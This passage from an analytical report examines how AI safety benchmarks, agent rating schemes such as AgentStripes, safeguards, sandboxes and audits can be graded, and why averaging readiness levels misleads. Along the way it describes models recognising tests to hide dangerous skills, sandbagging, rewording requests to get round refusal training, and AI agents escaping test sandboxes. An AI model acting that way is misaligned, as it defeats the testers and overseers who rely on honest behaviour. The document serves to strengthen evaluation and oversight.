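METR's suite measures a capability, whereas many safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output. Most of these benchmarks have had much less scrutiny than METR's suite. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. One reviewer classified each benchmark and a second checked the result, and the team advises reading the counts as indicative.

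| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Test only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Test isolated exchanges, with no follow-up messages | 143 |
| State which risks they do not cover | 72 |
| Distinguish degrees of harm | 36 |
| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 |

Few of these benchmarks would score above level 5 on Kwa's scale. Level 6 requires coverage of every sub-skill, and a test of isolated exchanges can't cover manipulation that builds over a long conversation. The 36 benchmarks that grade harm often use scales such as 1 to 5 without specifying whether the steps are equal, so averages of those grades have the same problem as averages of readiness levels.

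Yu and colleagues also object when people treat a benchmark's failure rate as the probability of harm. The rate depends on which prompts the designers chose, while the harm depends on what users ask. They propose a simple correction for each type of request:

frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. In the benchmark it refused 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful content and 80.6 per cent of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about four times higher for sexual content. Requests for sexual content also made up 5.93 per cent of real users' queries, against 0.14 per cent for hateful content. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of requests gives corrected frequencies of about 1.15 per cent for sexual content and 0.007 per cent for hateful content, a difference of more than 150 times. These figures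 follow the paper's appendix. A table in its main text swaps the results for sexual and violent content. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble real requests of the same type, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of real queries is biased.

A corrected figure can also reflect a product's popularity more than its safety. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how models respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In cases of attempted suicide, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the benchmark's standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues still estimated that the burden of harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assumed that it reached 59 per cent of these users and Claude 3 per cent. A health ministry might want that estimate, but it would mislead someone trying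 to choose the safer model.

Yu and colleagues wrote a 37-item checklist, grouped under ten recommendations, to help designers improve their benchmarks. Some items need only better reporting, such as listing the risks a benchmark leaves out. Others take sustained work, such as asking the people affected whether the scenarios match the harms they experience. Yu and colleagues tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse requests forbidden by government regulations or company policies. The benchmark met 7 items in full and 15 in part, and missed 15. Its designers had compared its coverage with that of earlier benchmarks and checked its automatic grader against human judgement. But they gave no confidence intervals and tested only single exchanges, mostly with prompts written by a language model.

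The result can't be converted into a readiness level, because reporting random seeds counts for as much as checking that scenarios represent real use, even though a mistake in the second could make the whole benchmark worthless. The checklist is more useful as a list of things to fix. None of its 37 items deals with models that recognise a test or manipulate their scores, so a benchmark could meet them all and still fall short of Kwa's level 7.

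### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability could hide a dangerous skill or behave better than it would in normal use. Testers would then see a reassuring score and no obvious sign of a problem.

Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 5 per cent of the situations that could prompt one, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent (5 × 0.2). If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 98 per cent of tests, they will measure 0.1 per cent. The successor will look ten times safer on the same benchmark, although it is just as dangerous in use.

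*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control as already "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its priorities include secure access for independent testers and evaluations that still work despite tendencies such as evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

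If tests that work under these conditions are still a research priority, assessors have little basis for assigning level 9 to any evaluation of the most capable models. Level 7 is more attainable, but mainly for evaluations of capabilities. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a model is hiding, because the skill is already there. It is much less helpful for measuring a tendency, such as a willingness to deceive, because the extra training may change the tendency, so a model that behaves well after fine-tuning may have behaved badly before it.

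Kwa's list of properties to measure includes sandbagging ability, which is even harder to rate. A model that was very good at sandbagging could deliberately do badly on a test of it and score as low as a model without the skill. Testers could train a model to underperform on purpose and check whether they can detect this with their methods. That would be good evidence about the methods, but only for models that hide their abilities in a similar way.

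## Scales for monitors, containment measures and audits

A monitor or containment measure has to work at the moment an AI system does something dangerous, whereas an evaluation only has to produce an accurate score. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the safeguard exists, whether it is switched on and whether anyone has seen it work.

### AgentStripes

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, describe a scale that gives one released version of an AI agent between 0 and 7 stripes. The team, from the Bengaluru company Algen.AI, rates 40 "capabilities" in 12 areas, including tool design, security and human oversight. Here the word means a property of how developers built the agent, and has nothing to do with how clever the model is. Several of the 40 are containment measures or monitors:

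- *Execution isolated*: code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and not directly on the host machine
- *Egress limited*: the model's output can't send the agent to arbitrary web addresses
- *Consequential actions controlled*: actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval or have some other limit
- *Runs monitored*: each run produces signals that let a person or program notice unusual behaviour in time to act
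- *Emergency stop*: a person can halt the agent quickly

Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). The rating describes the product as developers ship it. A safeguard that users have to switch on, or a rule that exists only in the agent's prompt, can earn at most 1.

Software first scans the agent's files for facts that limit the rating, such as a password left in the code. Three language models then each read a selection of the code and documentation, rate the capabilities and quote their evidence. A program discards any quote that doesn't appear in the cited file. The final rating is the median of the ratings that pass these checks, and at least two must pass.

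The strength of the evidence has a separate grade, with a credit, ε, attached to it.

| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, because nobody could assess the capability | 0.00 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
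| E5a | The assessor's sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Testing independent of both assessor and developer | 1.00 |

Code gets a credit of 0.90 for three capabilities that no run could demonstrate, such as fixing the versions of outside software. Naik and colleagues chose all these credits by judgement. The credits rank the evidence, but a credit of 0.70 doesn't mean a rating has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

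### From ratings to stripes

The credit for each capability combines its rating, r, with its evidence credit:

c = (r / 3) × ε

For example, adequate isolation that a judge has seen in the code gets a credit of (2 / 3) × 0.70, or about 0.47. The agent's score is the weighted average of these credits, multiplied by 100. Each capability has a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on how much harm a weakness in it could cause. The agent gets one stripe for every 12.5 points, up to seven stripes.

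Naik and colleagues illustrate the calculation with ten capabilities of an invented agent.

| Capability | Weight | Rating (r) | Evidence | ε | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | E2 | 0.70 | 0.467 |
| B | 3 | 3 | E2 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| C | 2 | 2 | E1 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| D | 2 | 1 | E2 | 0.70 | 0.233 |
| E | 2 | 3 | E2 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| F | 1 | 2 | E2 | 0.90 | 0.600 |
| G | 1 | 1 | E1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
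| H | 1 | not assessed | – | – | – |
| I (emerging) | 2 | 3 | E2 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| J (emerging) | 2 | 1 | E1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

Capabilities A to G have a weighted total of 6.8 out of a possible 14. I and J are "emerging" practices, which the team thought were not yet common, and they count only if they raise the score. Capability I raises it and J would lower it, so only I is added. Without H, the total is then 8.2 out of 16, or 51.25 points. If H counts as zero, the score is 48.24. The agent has therefore earned three or four stripes, depending on whether H is counted.

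*Runs monitored* and *Emergency stop* are both emerging practices, so an agent loses no points for having no monitoring. Even a high rating for monitoring would not show the monitor's catch rate.

Three gates can then hold an agent below the number of stripes its score has earned.

| Gate | Requirement | Limit if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | A rating of at least 1 for a documented purpose, instructions that let others run the agent, clear tool descriptions and protected secrets | 0 stripes |
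| Safety | A rating of at least 2 for limits on the length of runs, reporting of failures, separation of untrusted input from instructions, protected secrets, control of consequential actions and isolated execution | 1 stripe |
| Demonstration | Evidence from actual runs for every safety behaviour, meaning the capabilities in the safety gate except protected secrets | 2 stripes |

Isolated execution counts only for agents that run code. The demonstration gate has further steps, and the safety behaviour with the weakest evidence determines which one applies. Evidence from the developer's own runs allows up to four stripes, evidence from a public test suite or the assessor's sandbox allows up to six, and only independent testing allows seven. The invented agent has no evidence above E2, so it gets two stripes whatever the answer on H.

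The gates are cut-offs, so they need only the order of the ratings. The formula, however, divides r by 3, which turns the four ratings into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. This assumes that the step from no isolation to basic isolation counts for as much as the step from adequate to strong, and that adequate isolation counts for twice as much as basic isolation. The definitions of the ratings don't establish either assumption.

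The assumption of equal steps can change which of two agents looks better. With equal steps, a strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50, and an adequate safeguard in the code scores 0.47. If "adequate" were worth 0.8 instead of 0.67, the adequate safeguard would score 0.56 and rank higher.

Naik and colleagues tested other parts of the formula on 30 real agents by randomly varying the credits, weights and several other settings 2,000 times. At most one agent's final level changed in any trial. But they didn't vary the equal steps, and the gates determined almost every level. The steps would matter more for agents with better evidence, because three and four stripes have the same gate requirements, as do five and six, and only the score separates the levels in each pair.

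### What sandbox testing adds

In sandbox testing, the assessor runs the exact release in a closed environment with imitation data and attacks that the developer hasn't seen. To test isolated execution, the assessor writes at least ten programs that try to read the host machine's secrets, write files outside the permitted area or open a network connection. Each program runs at least five times, and the isolation must hold every time.

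If isolation rated adequate passes the test, its evidence moves from E2 to E5a and its credit rises from 0.47 to 0.67. The rating can also rise if the test reveals a protection that the judges missed when they read the code. If a program gets out, the rating can fall, and with a drop from 2 to 1 the agent would fail the safety gate and stay at one stripe. Testing can't make up for a safeguard that developers never built, such as an approval step.

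This is a better basis for a rating than code alone. Naik and colleagues give the example of an approval step that is in the code but that a setting turns off in live use. Only running the system would reveal this.

### Results and reliability

The 30 agents were public projects written mainly in Python. The team rated them from code and documentation without sandbox tests, so none could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. The most common weaknesses were in containment and approval. Isolated execution fell short in 16 projects, and control of consequential actions fell short in 15. For three frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, the only weakness in the safety gate was a safeguard that they included but left off by default.

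Naik and colleagues report a capability as experimental if Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, is below 0.667. Ten of the 40 capabilities fell below that line, and three of them are used in the gates:

- reporting of failures, with an alpha of 0.22
- separation of untrusted input from instructions, with 0.37
- whether others can run the agent, with 0.50

The last of these is less worrying than it looks because the judges gave a rating of 2 in 74 of 80 cases, and a few differences lower alpha sharply when nearly all ratings are the same. For the other two, the judges often disagreed about whether an agent had failed the gate.

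The three capabilities labelled "experimental" still help to set the level, so the label is only a warning. When the team removed them from the gates, five agents changed level. The team plans for the next version of the method to instead flag gate capabilities on which judges disagree about failures.

A high alpha wouldn't show that the ratings were correct, either. All the judges were Claude models, so they could easily make the same mistakes, and no human rated the agents for comparison. A second panel of judges that read the same files gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level as the first panel had. In a separate comparison of 22 agents, the selection of files also changed for most agents, and two panels agreed on only 11, which is no better than chance. Anyone comparing two agents' stripes should therefore check that the judges saw equivalent files for both.

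Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the rules after seeing early results on the same 30 agents, and that nothing yet shows that agents with more stripes fail less often. They advise against using a level to approve an agent for deployment. A level expires when the developer releases a new version, and an assessor has to repeat any assessment more than twelve months old before reusing it.

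### Ratings from published evidence

AgentStripes requires access to an agent's files. Assessors rating a whole field of defences usually have to work from published studies. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) does this for remotely controlled four-legged robots. The survey draws on 130 publications and sorts defences into those in use in the field, those validated in a laboratory and those still exploratory. It puts protections for the communication link at TRL 7 to 9, and most defences for the robot's perception and its human operator at TRL 3 to 5.

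Sabouri also grades the sources by how directly they apply. Only 15 report tests on four-legged robots. Another 74 are peer-reviewed studies from related fields, such as drones and self-driving cars, and the rest are mostly manufacturers' documents and notices of security flaws. Results from other machines may not carry over, since a delay of 50 milliseconds that has no noticeable effect on a wheeled robot can make a four-legged one miss a step on the stairs and fall.

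AI monitors have the same problem when the evidence comes from a different model or task. An assessor could report the level that the direct evidence supports as a minimum and name any indirect evidence that might justify a higher one. The survey has a single author, who gives explicit criteria so that others can repeat the ratings. Repeating them would be worthwhile because assessors in other fields have disagreed widely.

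### Known limits of current safeguards

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on the practices of its member AI developers, describes the weaknesses of each type of safeguard, including monitors and safeguards that change the model itself.

| Safeguard | How it works | Limits given in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers remove dangerous material from the training data | Much of this material is also useful in medicine or security, and a model may work out what is missing from harmless sources |
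| Unlearning | Developers remove specific knowledge after training | A little further training may restore it |
| Alignment training | Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests | Rewording a request can get round it, and training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo it |
| Prompted classifier | A language model reads inputs and outputs and judges whether they are harmful | Attackers can split a request into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts |
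| Linear probe | A simple classifier looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity | It usually needs retraining for each new version and may miss complex cases |
| Static analysis | Fixed rules look for known weaknesses in code | It can miss problems that depend on context |
| Human review | Staff check what automatic monitors have flagged | It is slow, hard to scale and raises privacy concerns |

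These limits show what a fair test has to include, but not how often a safeguard would fail, because none of them comes with a failure rate. Assessors should not give a prompted classifier a level for attacks spread over several accounts if testers have tried it only on single messages. A probe's level should lapse whenever developers update the model it reads. Alignment training that works when customers can only send messages to a model may be of very little use if they can also retrain it.

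The report contains stronger evidence for some safeguards. Anthropic trained classifiers on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and human testers attacked them for thousands of hours. The classifiers held up against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. The result covers only human attackers and this one type of attack.

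The Frontier Model Forum adds that a safeguard can become less effective as attackers find new ways round it. It also warns that a test result may depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real conditions, including the attackers' tools and financial incentives. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. This makes sense for readiness ratings too, since a safeguard that withstands a better-equipped attacker will probably withstand a worse-equipped one using similar methods.

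### When the contained system looks for gaps

The Frontier Model Forum argues that sandboxes limit the harm a model can do even if other safeguards fail. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed isolated.

These failures point to a problem with NASA's level 9, which requires a technology to have been proven in operation. A rocket engine faces heat and vibration on every flight, but neither is directed at its weakest weld. An AI agent that can't reach something it needs may try one route after another, so how well operation tests a sandbox depends on the agent as well as on the sandbox.

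A containment measure's clean record, like a monitor's, means little if the agent seldom attempted anything dangerous. Even a record with many attempted escapes may be a poor guide once the company installs a more capable agent, which may try methods the old one never found. An agent that finds a gap can also use it again, whereas a random fault may never recur.

Security engineers have always faced intelligent opponents, and they can reasonably call an encryption method proven after experts have spent years trying and failing to break it. This suggests that a sandbox's record should include deliberate escape attempts by capable attackers who know how the sandbox works. Such a record is weaker evidence for a sandbox than for an encryption method, which stays the same for years. Companies often change a sandbox's settings and connections, and the next model may be better at finding gaps than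 every attacker so far.

"Proven in operation" is therefore too broad a claim for a containment measure. As with other safeguards, the rating should name the models and attackers the measure has faced. It should also give the exact configuration and the number of escape attempts. Closing a gap changes the measure, so under the rule Lavin and colleagues apply to deployed systems, it would return to level 7 or lower until it passed new tests. The ten or more test programs in AgentStripes would be a reasonable start, but they cover only the escape routes the assessor thought of.

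### AI Assurance Levels

People outside a company seldom see its records of attempted escapes or missed alarms. They could rely on an auditor with access to confidential information, but they would need to know how far to trust the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible yet? |
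|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters switched off if needed, and a limited amount of internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attack testing, a review of documents and interviews with key staff | Yes, and early pilots have taken place |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, incident records and staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, looking for models that underperform on purpose, checking that the audited model is the one in use, and comparing policy with practice | Expected by mid-2026, given better protection of trade secrets and more standard methods |
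| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, with detailed logs and records of computing use | Extensive continuous monitoring, with authority to examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Verification designed to detect active attempts to deceive the auditor | No |

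The assurance level (AAL) measures confidence in the auditor's findings, whether good or bad. For example, an AAL-2 audit might find that one company's monitor misses 40 per cent of dangerous commands, while an AAL-1 audit might find that a competitor's monitor misses 5 per cent. The first company would have the higher assurance level even though its monitor appears to be worse.

The last column shows whether auditors can carry out an audit at each level. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, according to Brundage and colleagues, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical research and new arrangements between companies and auditors. Higher AALs are therefore less feasible, whereas higher TRLs indicate more developed technology. As a result, "level 1" without the name of the scale could mean either the least developed stage of a technology or the most developed kind of AI audit.

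Each AAL has several requirements, and an audit must meet all of them to reach that level. If auditors spent six months at a company but could only query its models, their audit would meet the AAL-2 requirement for duration but would still be an AAL-1 audit.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because accurate findings about one system can be misleading. An auditor might correctly report that the monitor on a public chatbot works well, without knowing that the company also runs an internal agent with wider permissions and no monitor. Safeguards that work separately may fail when combined. A company might also protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal, and a thief could then run it without any of the safeguards. Even a small change, such as a new tool for the agent or a less strict filter, can make a finding out of date, so Brundage and colleagues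 propose that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these levels can catch honest mistakes and confirm that a company has made a serious effort, but they are less likely to detect fraud. For example, they might well miss that a company had deleted failed containment tests from the logs it gave its auditors.

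## Combining levels by averaging, multiplying or taking the lowest

An AI system usually has several safeguards at different readiness levels, and the person who has to approve it may want a single figure for all of them. Most formulas for combining levels come from engineers on defence projects, who have wanted such a figure for ships and weapons. Each formula depends on assumptions about the distances between levels and about how much a strong component can make up for a weak one.

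### Averages

Suppose AI system A has a monitor and a containment measure, both at level 5. System B has a monitor at level 2 and a containment measure at level 7. A's average is 5 and B's is 4.5, so A appears more ready.

Readiness levels, like places in a race, give only an order. NASA could have labelled its levels with the cubes of the present numbers (1, 8, 27 and so on up to 729) without changing any technology's rank, but the comparison between A and B would have come out differently.

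| Labels | System A | System B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 and 5, average 5 | 2 and 7, average 4.5 | A |
| Cubes | 125 and 125, average 125 | 8 and 343, average 175.5 | B |

The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer either set of labels, so the averages can't settle which system is more ready.

Some comparisons hold under any labels that keep the order. Sorting each system's levels from lowest to highest and comparing them place by place shows which ones. A system with levels 4 and 7 beats one with levels 3 and 6 under any such labels because it is ahead in both places. A and B fail this check because A has the higher minimum and B has the higher maximum.

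Even if the steps between levels were equal, averaging would still be unsafe because a high level can compensate for a low one. Kujawski (2010), in a conference talk titled *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, borrows an example from Michael Lewis's book on the mortgage crisis. Every borrower in one pool of loans has a credit score of 615, while half the borrowers in another pool have 550 and half have 680. Both pools average 615, but the second is far more likely to suffer huge losses. Averaging the levels of a set of safeguards has the same problem if an attacker can choose which one to attack.

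### Integration levels and the System Readiness Level

Kujawski criticized an index that both multiplies and averages levels. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues designed it because TRLs overlook the links between components. Their 2009 paper, *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, gives the example of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost partly because two technologies that had been evaluated separately used different units of measurement.

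They therefore rate each link on a separate nine-level scale, the integration readiness level. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an imaginary link between a command monitor and the engineer who answers its alerts.

| Level | What the link has to show | Example for a monitor's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An identified interface | The team decides to send alerts through the company's messaging service |
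| 2 | A way for one side to influence the other | The monitor can trigger a message |
| 3 | A common language | The engineer's console can read the message |
| 4 | A check on the data | The console confirms that each alert arrived complete |
| 5 | Control of the link | The software can open, maintain and close the connection |
| 6 | Information structured for its intended use | Each alert identifies the command and the files at risk |
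| 7 | Verified performance against requirements | Alerts arrive within ten seconds when the service is busy |
| 8 | Tests of the completed link in the real system | Engineers stage dangerous commands and stop them in time |
| 9 | Successful operation | The link has worked during real incidents |

Sauser and colleagues say that many failed integrations never get past level 3, because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. In an earlier study, members of the group applied the scale to the Mars orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble telescope, and reported that it would have exposed the weak links. They already knew how those projects had turned out, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

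The System Readiness Level, or SRL, combines the two scales. Its calculation begins by dividing every TRL and integration level by 9, so that the highest value is 1. Each component then gets a score:

s_i = (1 / n_i) × Σ_j (IRL_ij / 9) × (TRL_j / 9)

Here IRL_ij is the integration level between components i and j. The sum covers every component that i connects to, plus i itself, whose link to itself counts as 9, and n_i is the number of terms. The index for the whole system is the plain average of the component scores.

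Kujawski's example has three components with TRLs of 9, 6 and 6. The link between components 1 and 2 is at integration level 1, the link between 2 and 3 is at level 7, and the link between 1 and 3 is at level 9. For component 3, the calculation is:

s_3 = (1 × 1 + 7/9 × 6/9 + 1 × 6/9) / 3 = (1 + 0.52 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.73

Kujawski then removed the link between 1 and 3 and calculated the index again.

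| Component | TRL | TRL ÷ 9 | Score with all three links | Score without the link from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Whole system | – | – | 0.58 | 0.52 |

With all three links, component 3 scores 0.73, although its own readiness is only 0.67. Component 1's level 9 raises that score through their proven link. Adding that link also raises the index from 0.52 to 0.58, even though the worst link in the system is still at level 1.

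In larger systems, the index can hide a weak component. An AI agent might have ten components, each linked to all the others. Nine components and the links between them are at level 9. The tenth is a monitor at TRL 1, and its links are at integration level 1. Each mature component scores 0.90 and the monitor scores 0.11, so the index is 0.82. Sauser and colleagues match scores from 0.80 to 0.89 with the production phase of a defence project, so this agent would appear ready for production even though nobody has built its monitor.

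A manager who looked at the ten separate scores would notice the problem. Sauser and colleagues recommend looking at the separate scores and write that nobody should evaluate a system on the single number alone. In their example, a naval system with 20 components has an index of 0.76. One component has a TRL of 9 but scores only 0.58, because both its links are at level 5 and both its neighbours are at TRL 6. This is useful to know, but the manager could learn it more directly from a list of the levels.

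### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying levels requires a meaningful zero as well as equal steps. Suppose one component has a TRL of 9 and a link at level 2, and another has a TRL of 4 and a link at level 4. The products are 18 and 16, so the first component ranks higher. If both scales ran from 0 to 8 instead of 1 to 9, the products would be 8 × 1 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, and the second component would rank higher.

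Numbering the levels from 0 instead of 1 leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and it would not change which of two systems has the higher average. Products need a true zero as well as equal gaps, and readiness has no true zero. Lavin and colleagues' scale for machine learning already starts at 0, so the starting point does vary in practice. Dividing every level by 9 doesn't help, because it only rescales the numbers.

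### The dispute over the index

Kujawski (2013) set out the mathematical objection again in a journal article, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, calling matrix operations on these levels "meaningless" because the levels are ordinal. Kujawski also warned that several major defence programmes had adopted the index without adequate scrutiny.

In his 2010 talk, Kujawski had also criticized the comparisons that Sauser's group used to justify the method. The group had compared it to a student's grade point average, which turns letter grades into numbers. Kujawski replied that a grade average doesn't multiply grades, and that a good mark in one area shouldn't excuse a failure in a critical technology. He added that the effort of raising a sensor from level 5 to level 7 is unrelated to the effort of doing so for a power system. The group had also compared the method to the risk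 priority number, which multiplies ratings for a possible fault. Kujawski cited work that found this number inconsistent for the same reason, so it was a poor precedent.

Sauser answered by email before the talk, and Kujawski showed extracts on a slide. Sauser wrote that his group could "equally present counter arguments" and that the index "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". He offered to provide their contact details but, according to Kujawski, never did.

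Satisfied users are some evidence that calculating the index is useful. A project team has to list every link and ask how well it works, which many teams might otherwise skip. But users could benefit from the list even if the final number meant nothing. A better test would compare the index with later delays and failures across many projects. Sauser and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that the index still needed trials on real cases. They don't appear to have published a reply to the 2013 article.

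The report by Sauser and colleagues contains a better defence of the index than the email. They accept that the index has the same limits as a grade average, and conclude that people should not use it to compare different systems, though they can still use it to follow one system over time. This restriction helps because, if some levels rise, none fall and the links stay the same, the index rises under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The size of the rise still depends on the numbering.

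With AI safeguards, levels often fall as well as rise. If a company replaces its model, a monitor may drop from level 6 to level 4 in the same month that a containment measure moves from 5 to 7. Whether the index rises or falls then depends on the labels again. The report also recommends the index for comparing alternative system designs, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about different systems. Kujawski's two versions, with and without a link, are alternative designs of this kind.

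Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, tried to fix the index. He accepted Kujawski's point that a mature component must not hide an immature one. In his version, each component's score is its TRL multiplied by two factors, one for its links and one for how ready industry is to manufacture it. Each factor equals 1 when the readiness it measures is adequate for the project's current stage, and Ross suggests capping both at 1. A component then can't score above its own TRL, which solves the problem with Kujawski's component 3.

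However, Ross still averages the component scores. If the links and manufacturing are adequate, components at levels 9, 9 and 3 give a system score of 7, the same as three components at level 7. Anyone who saw only the system score would again miss the weak component.

### Thresholds, counts and minimums

Using thresholds, counts or the lowest level requires only the order of the levels. Kujawski recommends counts and the lowest level. He reports the lowest TRL and the lowest integration level as a pair, (6, 1) in his example.

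| Method | Without the link from 1 to 3 | With all three links |
|---|---|---|
| System Readiness Level | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Threshold of 6 for every component and link | Fails | Fails |
| Count of components | Two at 6, one at 9 | Two at 6, one at 9 |
| Count of links | One at 1, one at 7 | One at 1, one at 7, one at 9 |
| Paired minimum | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |

The extra link raises the index but leaves the paired minimum unchanged, and a manager who sees the 1 knows where to look. Keeping the two numbers separate also avoids assuming that a 5 for a component is equivalent to a 5 for a link. Nothing establishes that equivalence, and a single minimum across both scales would depend on it.

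McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, mention a more elaborate alternative called tropical algebra. In one common form, taking the smaller of two numbers replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. Taking the smaller number requires only that the levels be ranked, but adding a TRL to an integration level again relies on the assumption that the steps between levels are equal.

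An operation can be valid for ordinal data and still be unsuitable. The median is valid, for example, but components at levels 9, 9 and 1 have a median of 9, which hides the component at level 1. System A ranks above system B by minimum (5 against 2) but below it by maximum (5 against 7). Both rankings stay the same under any relabelling that preserves the order of the levels, so the choice between minimum and maximum has to depend on whether the system needs all its components or only one.

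Sauser and colleagues object that the lowest score hides the components that are developing faster. A team could indeed raise nine of ten components without changing the minimum. Assessors can recover some of the lost detail by comparing the second-lowest levels when the lowest are equal, or by publishing the counts. Kujawski himself says neither the counts nor the paired minimum can be used to estimate the cost or time needed to reach the next stage.

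### Chains and redundant safeguards

Lavin and colleagues use the minimum rule for machine learning, and it already appeared in an earlier version of their scale, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020). They wrote the rule for ordinary products, in which data, models and other software have to work together.

Taking the lowest level suits a chain, where every part has to work. Suppose an AI agent's monitor is at level 7, the software that delivers its alerts is at level 4 and the engineers' procedure for stopping the agent is at level 8. If an alert never arrives, the monitor and the procedure are useless, so it makes sense to put the whole chain at level 4.

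Even for a chain, the lowest component level is best treated as an upper limit on the readiness of the whole. Three components could each reach level 7 in separate tests and then fail when engineers connect them. The minimum also doesn't account for length, so a chain of two components at level 7 gets the same rating as a chain of ten, which has more places to fail.

Redundant safeguards are different because any one of them can prevent the harm. Suppose a company has an isolated computer at level 8 and adds an experimental monitor at level 3 as a second defence. If the monitor doesn't interfere with the isolation, the company is no less protected than before. But under the minimum rule its rating falls from 8 to 3, so a company that wanted a good rating would have a reason to switch off a useful monitor.

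When safeguards are redundant, the highest level is a better summary, provided the most mature safeguard would be enough by itself. An assessor can apply both rules to a system that contains chains and alternatives, but must do so separately for each harm. Suppose the agent above also runs in a sandbox at level 6.

| Harm | Safeguards that could prevent it | Combined level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends confidential data to an outside server | The alert chain (level 4) or the sandbox (level 6) | 6 |
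| The agent deletes files inside the sandbox | The alert chain (level 4) | 4 |

A single minimum would give level 4 for both harms, and a single maximum would give level 8 because of the engineers' procedure. Neither would show that the sandbox helps with one harm and not the other.

Taking the maximum gives no credit for a second safeguard, although it may catch what the first one misses. How much the second safeguard adds depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail together.

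### Weighted scores for company safety frameworks

Raters also average grades when they assess AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) used 65 criteria to score twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The scores measure what the companies promise in these policies, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

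Each criterion gets one of seven scores, and each score has a definition in words.

| Score | How well the policy addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with limited information |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

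Stelling and colleagues use smaller steps at the ends of their percentage scale because they think distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than distinguishing the middle grades. That is a reason for having more grades there, but it doesn't show that moving from 25 to 50 is worth two and a half times as much as moving from 0 to 10. The percentages are labels for an ordered list of descriptions, but the team averages them as if the distances between grades were known.

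Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance each count for 25 per cent of the final score. Each area's score is a weighted average of its parts, and most of those parts are themselves weighted averages. The team set the weights below the top layer according to how important it judged each criterion to be. A criterion's weight in the final score is the product of the weights along its branch.

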